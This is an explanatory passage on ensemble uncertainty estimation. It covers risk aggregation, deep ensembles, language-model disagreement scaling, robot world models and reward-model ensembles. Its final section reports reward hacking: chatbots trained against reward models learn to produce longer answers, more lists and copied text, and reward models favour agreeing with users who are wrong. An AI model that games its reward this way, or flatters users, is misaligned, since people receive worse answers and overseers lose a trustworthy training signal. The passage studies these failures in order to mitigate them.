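A mean is the right summary for a single decision in which the expected loss is proportional to the probability. Suppose a precaution removes the whole risk and costs 5% of what a catastrophe would destroy. The mean risk in Bates's simulations was 9.65%, so the precaution is worth buying, even though the risk was below 3% in more than half of the simulations. A fund that used the median would reject the precaution and remain exposed to the few cases where the risk is very high.

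One of Bates's critics made the same point with a bet. A player wins only if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal chances of each. The probability of winning is either 1% or 49%, which averages 25%. A bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss is therefore worth $5 on average. A player who used the geometric mean of odds would put the chance of winning at 9% and refuse the bet.

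A median, unlike a mean, shows what a typical respondent believes and whether most respondents put the risk above some threshold. At least half of the safety leaders gave 25% or more, and a reporter who wants to describe their opinions should probably use that figure. The mean of 34% is higher partly because nine of them answered 70% or more. Those nine answers account for a large part of the average risk, so someone deciding how much to spend on prevention can ignore them only with reason to think they are wrong.

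When a forecast multiplies the probabilities of several steps, taking the median before multiplying can give a different result from taking it afterward. Suppose three people each estimate the probabilities of two steps. The first answers 0.9 and 0.1, the second 0.1 and 0.9, and the third 0.5 and 0.5. The median for each step is 0.5, and multiplying these medians gives 0.25. But the three people's own products are 0.09, 0.09 and 0.25, and their median is 0.09. To find what a typical respondent believes about the whole risk, an analyst has to multiply each person's answers before taking the median.

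When many trials share the same unknown probability, neither the mean nor the median estimate is enough to find the chance that none succeeds. "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, with a mean of 27 million and a median of 0.32. If the expected number were 27 million, an empty galaxy would be virtually impossible, while if it were 0.32, the galaxy would be empty about 73% of the time. Averaging the chance of an empty galaxy over the whole distribution gives a little over 50%.

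## What does an ensemble of neural networks fail to show?

Networks trained for the same task can agree closely and all be wrong, because they usually have the same design, training data and training method. An ensemble's disagreement reflects only the errors that differ between its members, not the errors they share, like $c$ in the earlier model of forecasters. Training can also make the disagreement much too small or much too large for reasons unrelated to what the networks have learned. Even so, disagreement often identifies the least reliable predictions, and data with known outcomes can be used to partly correct its size.

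### How a deep ensemble works

In a deep ensemble built with the method of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, each network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for every input. The networks, often five, differ only in their random starting weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and the order of their training examples.

During training, each example with true value $y$ adds a penalty of

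$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2 .$$

The first term is large when a network makes a big error but predicts a small variance. The second term grows with the variance, so always predicting a huge variance is also penalized. The average penalty is smallest when the predicted variance equals the average squared error.

Networks that output only a best guess don't show how random the outcome is. Suppose five networks learn to predict the roll of a fair die. The guess with the smallest average squared error is 3.5, and with enough examples all five networks will guess very close to that. Their disagreement will be close to zero, although the rolls have a standard deviation of 1.7. More training would bring the guesses closer together without making the next roll any easier to predict.

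A variance output doesn't help if the penalty is wrong. Singh (2026) found this problem in RWM-U, a model by Li, Krause and Hutter that predicts the movements of a four-legged robot (*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*). Its code draws a random prediction from each network's distribution and penalises the squared error of that draw. On average the penalty is $(y-\mu)^2+\sigma^2$, so a smaller variance always lowers it, however noisy the real outcomes are. In the released model, the typical error one step ahead was about 1,800 times the standard deviation the networks gave.

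Singh then trained the same kind of output on artificial data with known noise. With RWM-U's penalty, the standard deviations were 22 times too small. With the usual penalty, they were about right on average but missed most of the variation in noise between inputs. The mistake seems rare. Singh examined ten other public programs with this kind of variance output, and only one offered the faulty penalty, as an option.

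### The entropy split for classifiers

A classifier gives a probability to each of several labels, and researchers usually measure its uncertainty by entropy instead of variance. The entropy of a set of probabilities $p_k$ is $H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$, in bits. A certain answer has an entropy of zero and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. If $M$ members give the predictions $q_m$, and $\bar q$ is their average, then

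$$H(\bar q)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(q_m)+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{KL}(q_m\,\|\,\bar q).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they are the same. The equation has the same structure as the law of total variance, and researchers usually interpret its terms the same way. They treat the average entropy of the members as aleatoric uncertainty and the average divergence, which measures the members' disagreement, as epistemic uncertainty.

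| Two members' probabilities of "yes" | Entropy of the average | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 90% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 90% and 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 |

The first two pairs both have an average prediction of 50%, and the split distinguishes them. But it doesn't show why two members both give 50%. The event may be as random as a coin toss, or both members may lack the same piece of information.

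*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) describes a model that ignores the preceding text and always gives each word a probability equal to its overall frequency in the language. This model is perfectly calibrated, since words it gives a 5% probability appear 5% of the time. An ensemble of these models would have no disagreement, so the split would attribute all their uncertainty to randomness in the language, even though anyone who had read the start of the sentence could predict the next word much better.

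Members that agree on 90% may also be confidently wrong. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, derive the entropy split from a measure of how badly the members' predictions fit the true probabilities $p$. The derivation also produces a third term, the bias, which is $\mathrm{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,p)$. If the true probability is 50%, two members that both give 90% have a bias of 0.53 bits. That is as large as the disagreement between members at 10% and 90%, but it can't be calculated from the members' outputs alone because it depends on the true probabilities, which researchers know only in artificial tests.

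The same theorem applies to numerical predictions. When squared error replaces the logarithmic penalty, the theorem's three terms are the squared error of the members' average, the variance of their means, and their average variance. Switching between entropy and variance therefore doesn't reveal an error the members share.

### Disagreement that training creates or removes

Good training can remove informative disagreement. Young shows this by modifying the earlier example, in which a hidden coin toss determines the labels of one type of input, so that the labels match the toss only 90% of the time. Someone who knew the toss would put the chance of a positive label at 10% or 90%, and someone who didn't should put it at 50%. An ensemble could represent this ignorance by having half its members at 10% and half at 90%, which gives 0.53 bits of disagreement, the correct amount of epistemic uncertainty.

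In Young's setting, however, networks learn from many rounds of the problem, each with a new toss. A forecast of 50% does best over all the rounds, so every well-trained member gives 50%. In an experiment with eight small networks, disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.53 bits. The networks' forecasts were right, but their agreement did not show that someone who knew the toss could do much better.

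The opposite problem occurs when a network has more weights than training examples, so many different settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. Young analyses it for linear regression. The smallest case has two inputs, two weights and one training example, and the model predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Suppose the example has inputs (1, 0) and a true value of 3. Training moves the first weight to 3. The second weight's input is zero, so the weight doesn't affect the error and training leaves it at its random starting value.

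For a new input of (1, 1), a member's prediction is 3 plus its starting value of $w_2$. The members' predictions therefore have the same standard deviation as the normal distribution from which the engineer drew the starting weights, whether that is 0.1 or 10. The ensemble fits the training data perfectly in both cases, and neither standard deviation depends on how uncertain the second weight is.

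The general case works the same way. Let $X$ be the table of training inputs, with one row per example, and let $y$ be the list of true values. Training changes the weights only in directions that appear in the rows of $X$. Let $P$ be the projection onto all the other directions, which keeps only the part of the weights that the training data can't affect. A member that starts with weights $w_0$ ends with

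$$w_\infty=Pw_0+X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y .$$

The last term is the same for every member, so all the disagreement comes from $Pw_0$. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of $\alpha$, the variance of the members' predictions for a new input $x$ is

$$\alpha^2\lVert Px\rVert^2 .$$

Now suppose the true weights come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $\tau$. The correct variance after seeing the data is $\tau^2\lVert Px\rVert^2$, so the ensemble's standard deviation is wrong by a factor of $\alpha/\tau$, which can be any size. But $\lVert Px\rVert$ appears in both formulas, so the ensemble still ranks new inputs correctly from least to most uncertain. Multiplying every standard deviation by $\tau/\alpha$ would correct the error.

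Young tested the formula on ensembles of 256 linear models with 60 weights and 20 training examples. The measured variance typically differed from the formula by 1.9%, and it gave the right uncertainty only when $\alpha$ equaled $\tau$. Osband and colleagues had shown in 2018 that an ensemble can give the right uncertainty if its starting weights come from the same distribution as the true ones. Nobody knows that distribution for a large network. Engineers choose the starting scale to make training work well and often stop training early, so practical ensembles probably fall between Young's two cases. The exact formula doesn't apply to large networks, because they aren't linear.

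Engineers often check an ensemble by adding training data and seeing whether the disagreement shrinks. Young argues that this is a poor test because new data can increase epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two fair coins have landed, and the task is to predict the second. Knowing how the first landed would not help, so the uncertainty about the second is pure chance. A sensor then reports that the two coins match. The second coin still has a 50% chance of being heads, but anyone who knew how the first landed would now know the answer. All of the uncertainty has become epistemic, and a measure that always shrinks with more data would not show that increase.

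### Visible and invisible uncertainty in language models

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much of language models' avoidable error appears as disagreement among the models. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect forecaster would have some loss, called the irreducible loss $E$. For a calibrated model, all loss above $E$ is epistemic uncertainty.

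Combining several models' predictions gives a lower loss than the models have on average. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call this improvement the visible part of the uncertainty, because it comes from the members' disagreement. The invisible part is the avoidable loss that remains after pooling. If $\bar L$ is the members' average loss and $L_{\text{pool}}$ is the loss of their combined prediction, then

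$$\bar L-E=\underbrace{(\bar L-L_{\text{pool}})}_{\text{visible}}+\underbrace{(L_{\text{pool}}-E)}_{\text{invisible}} .$$

Suppose the members have an average loss of 2.3 bits per token, their pool has a loss of 2.0, and the irreducible loss is 1.0. The visible part is then 0.3 bits and the invisible part is 1.0, so disagreement reveals 23% of the avoidable error. If the members gave identical predictions, pooling would change nothing and the visible part would be zero.

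The study mainly used the logarithmic pool with equal weights. Under this rule, the visible part depends only on the members' predictions, so anyone can calculate it without knowing which token came next. Averaging the probabilities or using the disagreement term of the entropy split gave similar trends.

The main comparisons covered 72 combinations of public models and 35 settings of small models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained to predict text one character at a time. They tested the models on web pages collected in August 2026, to limit overlap with the public models' training data. Ensemble members from the Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi families differ only in their random seed, the number that determines choices such as the starting weights. The Qwen ensembles pair models of similar size from two generations, so their members also differ in training data and method.

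Both parts shrink as models grow, roughly following a power law $N^{-\gamma}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and each part has its own exponent $\gamma$. The last two columns show the drop these exponents imply for a model with ten times as many parameters.

| Family | Visible exponent | Invisible exponent | Fall in visible part | Fall in invisible part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.138–0.200 | 0.285 | 27–37% | 48% |
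| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 0.162 | 0.240 | 31% | 42% |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 0.152 | 0.256 | 30% | 45% |
| Qwen | 0.118 | 0.276 | 24% | 47% |
| Delphi | 0.200 | 0.326 | 37% | 53% |
| Character models | 0.082 | 0.170 | 17% | 32% |

(The paper gives two different visible exponents for Pythia.) In every family, the invisible part falls faster than the visible part, so disagreement reveals a growing share of the avoidable error as the total shrinks. If the visible share were 20% at some size, then under the Qwen exponents it would rise to 26% for models ten times larger and 34% for models a hundred times larger, still leaving about two-thirds of the avoidable error invisible.

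The visible part seems to fall slowly because larger models still disagree about the hardest tokens. More training data did little to reduce it in the character models after an early phase, and more preceding text made little difference after the first few tokens. It was larger, however, on unusual, specialised text such as chess games, chemical formulas and formal mathematical proofs.

The main weakness of these results is that nobody knows the irreducible loss of human text. The visible part doesn't depend on it, but the invisible part and the visible share do. In the earlier example, lowering the assumed value from 1.0 to 0.5 bits reduces the visible share from 23% to 17%, and raising it to 1.5 bits increases the share to 38%. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues repeated their calculations over a range of plausible values, and for some of them the share rises only slightly with size.

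The shape of the trend at larger sizes is also uncertain. If the total avoidable loss, rather than only its invisible part, follows a power law, the fitted curves eventually give a visible share above 100%, which is impossible. Both versions fit the model sizes tested so far about equally well. As another check, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated the avoidable error from the gap between each member and a much larger model, such as the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The visible share again generally grew with size in all five families, though its level depended on the larger model chosen. This method can't detect errors that the larger model also makes.

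Treating avoidable loss as epistemic uncertainty also requires the models to be calibrated. Tests on 45 public models support this assumption, since correcting their probabilities reduced their loss by less than 0.34%. Most of the invisible error therefore doesn't come from probabilities that are consistently too high or too low. A well-calibrated model can still fail to use a great deal of the information in the text, as the model that predicts from word frequencies alone does.

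### Members that share their early training

Training several large models from scratch is expensive. A cheaper way to make an ensemble is to train one model part of the way, copy it, and then continue training each copy on the remaining data in a different order. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried this with character models and compared the copies with models trained separately from the start. If the copies share a fraction $s$ of their training, the fitted formula for the proportion of disagreement lost is

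$$0.857\,s^{0.445},$$

which is close to a square root, so even a short shared start removes a lot.

| Share of training in common | Disagreement lost |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 17% |
| 12.5% | 34% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 62.5% | 70% |
| 90% | 82% |

The 63% for copies that share half their training comes from the fitted curve, since the experiments split the models after 0.5%, 2.5%, 12.5% and 62.5% of training. The figure for copies that share 90% lies beyond the tested range and is probably too low, because the formula falls short at 100%. Models that share all their training are identical and must lose all their disagreement, but the formula gives a loss of 86%. The largest of these models had only about 170 million parameters, and nobody has shown that the formula holds for models thousands of times larger.

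For small differences, this measure of disagreement behaves like a variance, so a 63% drop reduces the standard deviation by about 39% (the square root of 0.37 is about 0.61). An analyst who didn't know about the shared training would see the members agree more closely and might wrongly conclude that they were more reliable.

Many engineers save even more computing power with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of added ones. In the character models, pairs of LoRA adapters added after 62.5% of the full training disagreed a quarter to half as much as complete copies that continued from the same point. By the formula, the complete copies keep about 30% of the disagreement between independent models, so the LoRA pairs would keep roughly 8–15%. Larger adapters improved the individual models, but the pairs still disagreed less than half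 as much as complete copies. Ensembles of reward models, which often start from the same trained language model, may also lose disagreement this way.

Mühlematter and colleagues (2026) found that LoRA ensembles had good diversity and calibration in classification tasks. But they compared LoRA ensembles with other ensembles built on a shared network, whereas Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared them with models trained independently from the beginning, so a LoRA ensemble could do well in the first comparison and poorly in the second.

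Engineers can also add a penalty during training to make members disagree more. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried this, disagreement increased at every model size, but mostly because the individual members became less accurate. That loss of accuracy largely cancelled the benefit of combining them.

### Tests on models of the physical world

A world model predicts how a robot or its surroundings will change after each action, so that a control program can practise inside it instead of in reality. RWM-U combines five such predictors and gives the control program a lower reward wherever they disagree. For this to work, disagreement should be high where the model is wrong. However, the five predictors share a network that contains about 89% of each one's parameters, so they are far from independent.

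Singh measured how often the robot's actual movements fell within one standard deviation of the ensemble's average prediction. If errors are normally distributed, this should happen 68% of the time for a calibrated ensemble. Singh tested the released model, newly trained ensembles with the same shared network, and an ensemble of five completely separate networks. Each step lasts a fiftieth of a second, so 100 steps take two seconds.

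| Ensemble of five | One step ahead | First 100 steps, continuing from the average | First 100 steps, each member continuing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 16% | 5% | 33% |
| New models with a shared network | 36% | 8% | 46% |
| New models with separate networks | 50% | 15% | 60% |

Even separate networks covered only 15% of outcomes, over both the first 100 steps and longer forecasts, when the program followed RWM-U's method. Much of this shortfall arises because the method averages the five predictions after each step and starts all five members from that average in the next. Suppose each step adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 to each member's prediction. After 100 steps, the predictions would have a standard deviation of 10 if each member had continued from its own prediction, but only 1 if they had restarted from the average each time, because only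 the latest errors would separate them. The average itself would have drifted from the truth by about 4.5.

When each member continued from its own predictions, the separate networks' coverage rose to 60%. Their coverage was 50% one step ahead, before any such drift. Their average squared error at that step was still 2.6 times what their disagreement implied, which is consistent with errors that all five share.

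The figures for the new models come from only four stretches of movement by one robot. The released model's figures come from twenty stretches, but it may have trained on some of them. The separate networks had about three and a half times as many parameters as the shared design. When Singh compared ensembles of equal size, the advantage of separate networks was too small for the test to confirm. Singh did not train a control program, so the tests don't show how much the narrow ranges would harm a robot's behaviour.

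Disagreement can also become a poor guide to error in unfamiliar situations. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested five predictors of a simulated running cheetah, all built on the same frozen image-recognition network. It measured the rank correlation between disagreement and error, which is 1 when the two orderings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.68 when the actions came from a program trained for the task. With random actions it was 0.03, so disagreement gave almost no indication of which predictions were worst. A further test varied the starting situation and the actions separately, and the correlation weakened as either became less familiar.

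The predicted outcomes of different actions were also closer together than the real outcomes, and they moved towards situations in the training data. This shows how predictors can appear to agree when they are wrong, since each may be replacing an unfamiliar outcome with a familiar one, but Vakalis does not establish that it caused the low correlation. Vakalis also cites Berger and colleagues, who found that disagreement in another type of world model could fall while its physical errors grew.

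Disagreement tracked error better in two other model families that Vakalis tested on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar situations, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.42. Combining disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data slightly improved the ranking for the original five predictors but made it slightly worse in both of the other families. An engineer therefore has to test the particular model to find out whether disagreement tracks error in unfamiliar situations.

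### Using the ranking and correcting the scale

Many uses of an ensemble need only the ranking of its standard deviations. A company that can afford to have people check 5% of a system's answers needs to know which answers are least reliable, and halving every standard deviation would not change which ones it picks. The same is true of choosing which examples to label for further training. But an estimate of how often the error will exceed some dangerous level depends directly on the size of the standard deviations.

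In the released robot model, disagreement ranked errors over 100 steps with a rank correlation of 0.90. Some of that correlation is easy to achieve, because errors tend to grow as a forecast gets longer, so a count of steps would also rank late predictions as worse. But disagreement did better than the step count, and in a test on 70 shorter stretches it also did better than the size of the predicted movement. It was better at identifying which stretches were hard to predict than at finding the worst moments within a stretch. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues similarly found that, in larger public language models, disagreement predicted estimated avoidable error better than a single model's entropy did.

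Ensembles can also improve predictions, but in most of the comparisons by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, a single larger model with the same total number of parameters predicted ordinary text better than an ensemble. The gap generally narrowed as the models grew, and some ensembles predicted specialised text better than the single model.

An analyst can correct the scale by recalibrating the ensemble on held-out data, meaning examples not used in training. The simplest method multiplies every standard deviation by one number, chosen so that the resulting ranges cover 68% of the held-out outcomes. For the released robot model, this multiplier was 6.6 for forecasts one step ahead, 31 over 100 steps and 42 over 368 steps. Applying the one-step multiplier to 100-step forecasts would leave their ranges nearly five times too narrow.

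Singh therefore calculated a separate multiplier for each forecast length, using nine recordings of the released model's robot, and tested it on the tenth. Singh repeated this until each recording had been used as the test. Ranges of one standard deviation then covered close to 68% of outcomes at every length. But ranges of two standard deviations covered only 84% over 100 steps, whereas a normal curve would give 95%, so outcomes outside that range were about three times as common as expected. The real errors had heavier tails than a normal curve, so the multiplier corrected the middle of the distribution but left the tails too thin.

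Singh tested new models on unseen recordings. Over 100 steps, coverage was 67% for all the tests combined, but only 72 of 180 individual combinations of multiplier, recording and forecast length had coverage close enough to the target. An ensemble can therefore have the right coverage on average while its ranges are too wide in some situations and too narrow in others.

Recalibration also depends on future cases resembling the held-out ones. A multiplier learned from a robot walking on flat ground may be wrong on stairs. In Vakalis's test with random actions, a multiplier could have corrected the average width of the ranges, but the predictions with the widest ranges would still have been no more likely to be wrong than the others.

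Recalibration cannot correct some kinds of ignorance. In Young's example with the hidden coin toss, a network that always gives 50% is already perfectly calibrated, because half the labels over many rounds are positive. Only a labelled example of the second input type would improve the forecast, by changing it to 82% or 18%.

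## Can several reward models reveal an error they share?

Comparing several reward models can't reveal an error they all make, because their scores would look the same if the answers deserved them. Their disagreement can expose mistakes that only some of them make, and combining their scores makes training somewhat safer. But a rule that penalises disagreement can rank a bad answer that every model overrates above a good answer on which they differ.

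### How a reward model learns

A company that wants a chatbot to give helpful answers can't write a formula for helpfulness, so it shows people two answers to the same question and asks which is better. A reward model learns from these choices to score new answers, and the company then trains the chatbot to earn high scores.

Engineers usually start from a pretrained language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. If two answers score $r_1$ and $r_2$, the standard assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers the first with probability

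$$\sigma(r_1-r_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}} .$$

A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the network's weights to maximize the probability of the choices people made.

The 73% describes how people would choose between the two answers, not how sure the reward model should be of its own scores. Most reward models output only a best guess, without a full distribution, so a model could give 4.2 both to an answer like thousands in its training data and to one unlike any of them.

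Errors in people's choices can also pass into every model that learns from them. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) describes an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons between article summaries. The resulting model simply copied the articles' opening sentences. The project's researchers blamed hurried raters, who had preferred copied sentences because copying is an easy way to be accurate. A second reward model trained on the same comparisons would probably have learned the same preference.

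### Higher scores and worse answers

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a language model writes $n$ answers and a program returns the one the reward model scores highest. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Both methods search for high scores, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as what happens when further search raises the score but lowers the true quality.

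Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. It provided the labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, from which reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned. As the search continued, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller models' own scores kept rising. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the gold score followed

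$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the new distribution of answers and the original one. The score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per question, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both led to better gold scores.

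Simple noise can't explain the fall. If each score were the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, picking higher-scoring answers would still improve quality, but by less than the scores suggested. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have a different distribution or that something else also contributes, such as a flaw that matters only for unusual answers.

### Three rules for combining scores

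If different reward models overrate different answers, an ensemble should be harder to fool. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ of one answer:

$$\bar R=\frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i,\qquad \min_i R_i,\qquad \bar R-\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i(R_i-\bar R)^2 .$$

The scores from several reward models can be combined by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty of $\lambda$ times the variance. The last two are called conservative because they give a score below the mean when the models disagree. Suppose one model out of three overrates a bad answer, so that it gets scores of 2, 2 and 8, while a good answer gets 3.5 from all three. The mean ranks the bad answer higher, 4 to 3.5. The lowest score ranks the good answer higher, 3.5 to 2, and so does the variance penalty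 with $\lambda = 1$, which reduces the bad answer's score to −4 and leaves the good answer's at 3.5.

The same rules make the result worse when all three models are biased toward long answers. Suppose a long, bad answer scores 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1, and a short, good one scores 3, 4 and 5.

| Rule | Bad answer | Good answer | Bad answer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Lowest score | 4.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
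| Mean minus the variance | 4.99 | 3.33 | 1.7 |

The models give the bad answer similar scores, so the penalty barely affects it. The good answer loses two-thirds of a point because its scores vary more. A larger penalty would widen the gap further.

### Putting scores on a common scale

Variances like these are meaningful only if the models' scores are on the same scale. Training depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same question, so adding any constant to all of a model's scores for that question doesn't change its predictions.

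Suppose the first model in the example adds 2 to both its scores and the third subtracts 2. The bad answer's scores become 6.9, 5.0 and 3.1, and the good one's become 5, 4 and 3. The gap between each model's two scores is unchanged, and so are the mean scores. But the variance of the bad answer's scores rises from 0.007 to 2.4, so with a penalty of 1 the good answer now wins by 0.7. If the shifts were reversed, the bad answer would win by 4.1, so the outcome depends on constants that have nothing to do with quality or uncertainty.

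Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, solve this by adding a small term to the training loss, the square of the sum of each pair's scores, which pushes the average score towards zero. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes this step as crucial and often overlooked. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, say that correcting each model by a single constant is not enough, because the arbitrary constant can differ from question to question. The units matter too, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. A variance penalty that suits one ensemble may therefore be far too strong for another.

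### The first experiments

In earlier work on simulated robots and Atari games, ensembles had often reduced the number of human comparisons needed. Gleave and Irving tried the same idea on summaries, where 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take one person more than four years of full-time work. They made copies of one pretrained language model, gave each a new random final layer, and trained each on a random half of the data. For further training, they chose the comparisons on which the copies disagreed most. After 4,096 comparisons, the ensemble was no more accurate than a model trained on randomly chosen ones.

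To find out why, they replaced the human raters with a model whose exact probabilities they knew, so they could calculate the ensemble's error on each pair. The rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its error was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. A correlation of 0.36 explains about 13% of the variation in error. But the ensemble's average probabilities were well calibrated. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they came from one pretrained model. Later researchers measured this effect in the language models discussed in the previous section. However, Gleave and Irving tested only one task, and random selection may be unusually hard to beat on that task.

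Coste and colleagues got more encouraging results in 2023. They repeated Gao and colleagues' design with public models and a gold model of 7 billion parameters. The five reward models in each ensemble differed only in the random initialization of their final layer and the order of their training data. In some experiments, they also reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

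With best-of-$n$ sampling from up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single model. Taking the mean led to overoptimization with noisy labels, but the two conservative rules showed none. The improvement looks smaller in direct comparisons, where the ensembles' chosen answers beat a single model's about 58% of the time with noisy labels and reward models of 44 million parameters.

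Under reinforcement learning, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues also added a small penalty for moving the language model away from its starting point. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which greatly reduced quality. With noisy labels, the variance among the reward models grew about 2.5-fold during training under the mean rule, but only about 20% under the variance penalty. This suggests that the variance penalty steered the language model away from answers that only some reward models overrated.

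The design favoured ensembles because the randomly reversed labels gave the five models no common bias to learn. People labelling in a hurry might consistently favour long answers or copied sentences. The design also counted the gold model's errors as correct.

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google used real human choices for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each model five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. At the largest size, they agreed with human choices between summaries 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time.

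They then built ensembles of five and measured how often the chosen summary beat one from the original language model. These are the results for the largest reward models, combined by the mean:

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining but separate fine-tuning | 87.3% |
| Five with separate pretraining | 90% |

Separate pretraining more than doubled the benefit of an ensemble. The combining rules mostly performed similarly, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same human choices, so it could have shared some of the ensemble's errors. PaLM 2, a general-purpose model not trained on those choices, also rated the ensembles higher, but its ratings showed more overoptimization under reinforcement learning than the judge's did.

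Eisenstein and colleagues also examined the answers and found five flaws that even the separately pretrained ensembles rewarded. About 8% of the answers in the human comparisons were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the chatbot's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Training can move a language model's answers far from those that people compared, where all the reward models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

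Pretraining five models is expensive, so engineers have looked for cheaper ensembles. Some use one network with several final layers, some train small LoRA adapters, and some average the weights of several models. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than separate final layers did. All of these methods save money by sharing pretraining, which Eisenstein and colleagues found most useful to keep separate.

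Newer reward models still share biases. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five, including four recent ones, on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer. All five scored agreement with the user higher more than 24% of the time, and the worst did so 63% of the time. Adjusting the models' internal signals could not reduce this without side effects, such as making them less likely to favour agreement when the user was right.

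### Why the scores alone can't reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of an ensemble's scores can identify a shared error without outside evidence or further assumptions. Write each score as the answer's true quality $q$ plus an error $e_i$. For any number $h$,

$$q+e_i=(q+h)+(e_i-h).$$

If the true quality were higher by $h$ and every model's error were lower by $h$, the scores would not change. The bad answer's scores of 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 could come from a quality of 2 with a shared error of 3, or from a quality of 5 with no shared error. The variance of the scores is 0.007 in both cases.

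They also calculate how much a search can exploit such errors. Suppose the shared error and each model's individual error each have a standard deviation of one point across answers. The mean of $J$ models then has an error variance of $1+1/J$. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal curve's, the highest-scoring of $K$ answers is overrated on average by at most $\sqrt{2(1+1/J)\log K}$ points.

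| Number of models | Best of 32 answers | Best of 12,500 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 4.3 |

These are upper limits, and actual overrating may be much smaller. Most of the reduction in the limit comes from going from one model to five, and searching more answers can cancel the benefit of adding models. The limit is higher when a thousand models are used to search 12,500 answers than when one model is used to search 32.

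Afrin and Shihab tested six rules with five reward models on school mathematics problems with exact answers. For each of 120 test problems, each rule selected one of 32 attempts by a small language model. The plain mean selected a correct attempt for 12 problems, and the lowest-score and variance-penalty rules each did so for 13, which is not a meaningful difference. Ensembles of five selected slightly better attempts than single models and overrated them less. Only 3% of the language model's attempts were correct, so the test had little power to distinguish the rules.

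### Reward models that output a distribution

Some reward models output a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) trains them to maximise the probability that a value drawn from the preferred answer's distribution exceeds one drawn from the other's. With independent normal distributions, that probability is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\right),$$

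where $\Phi$ gives the probability below a point on the standard normal curve. If the means differ by one point, the first answer should win 92% of the time when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% of the time when both are 2.

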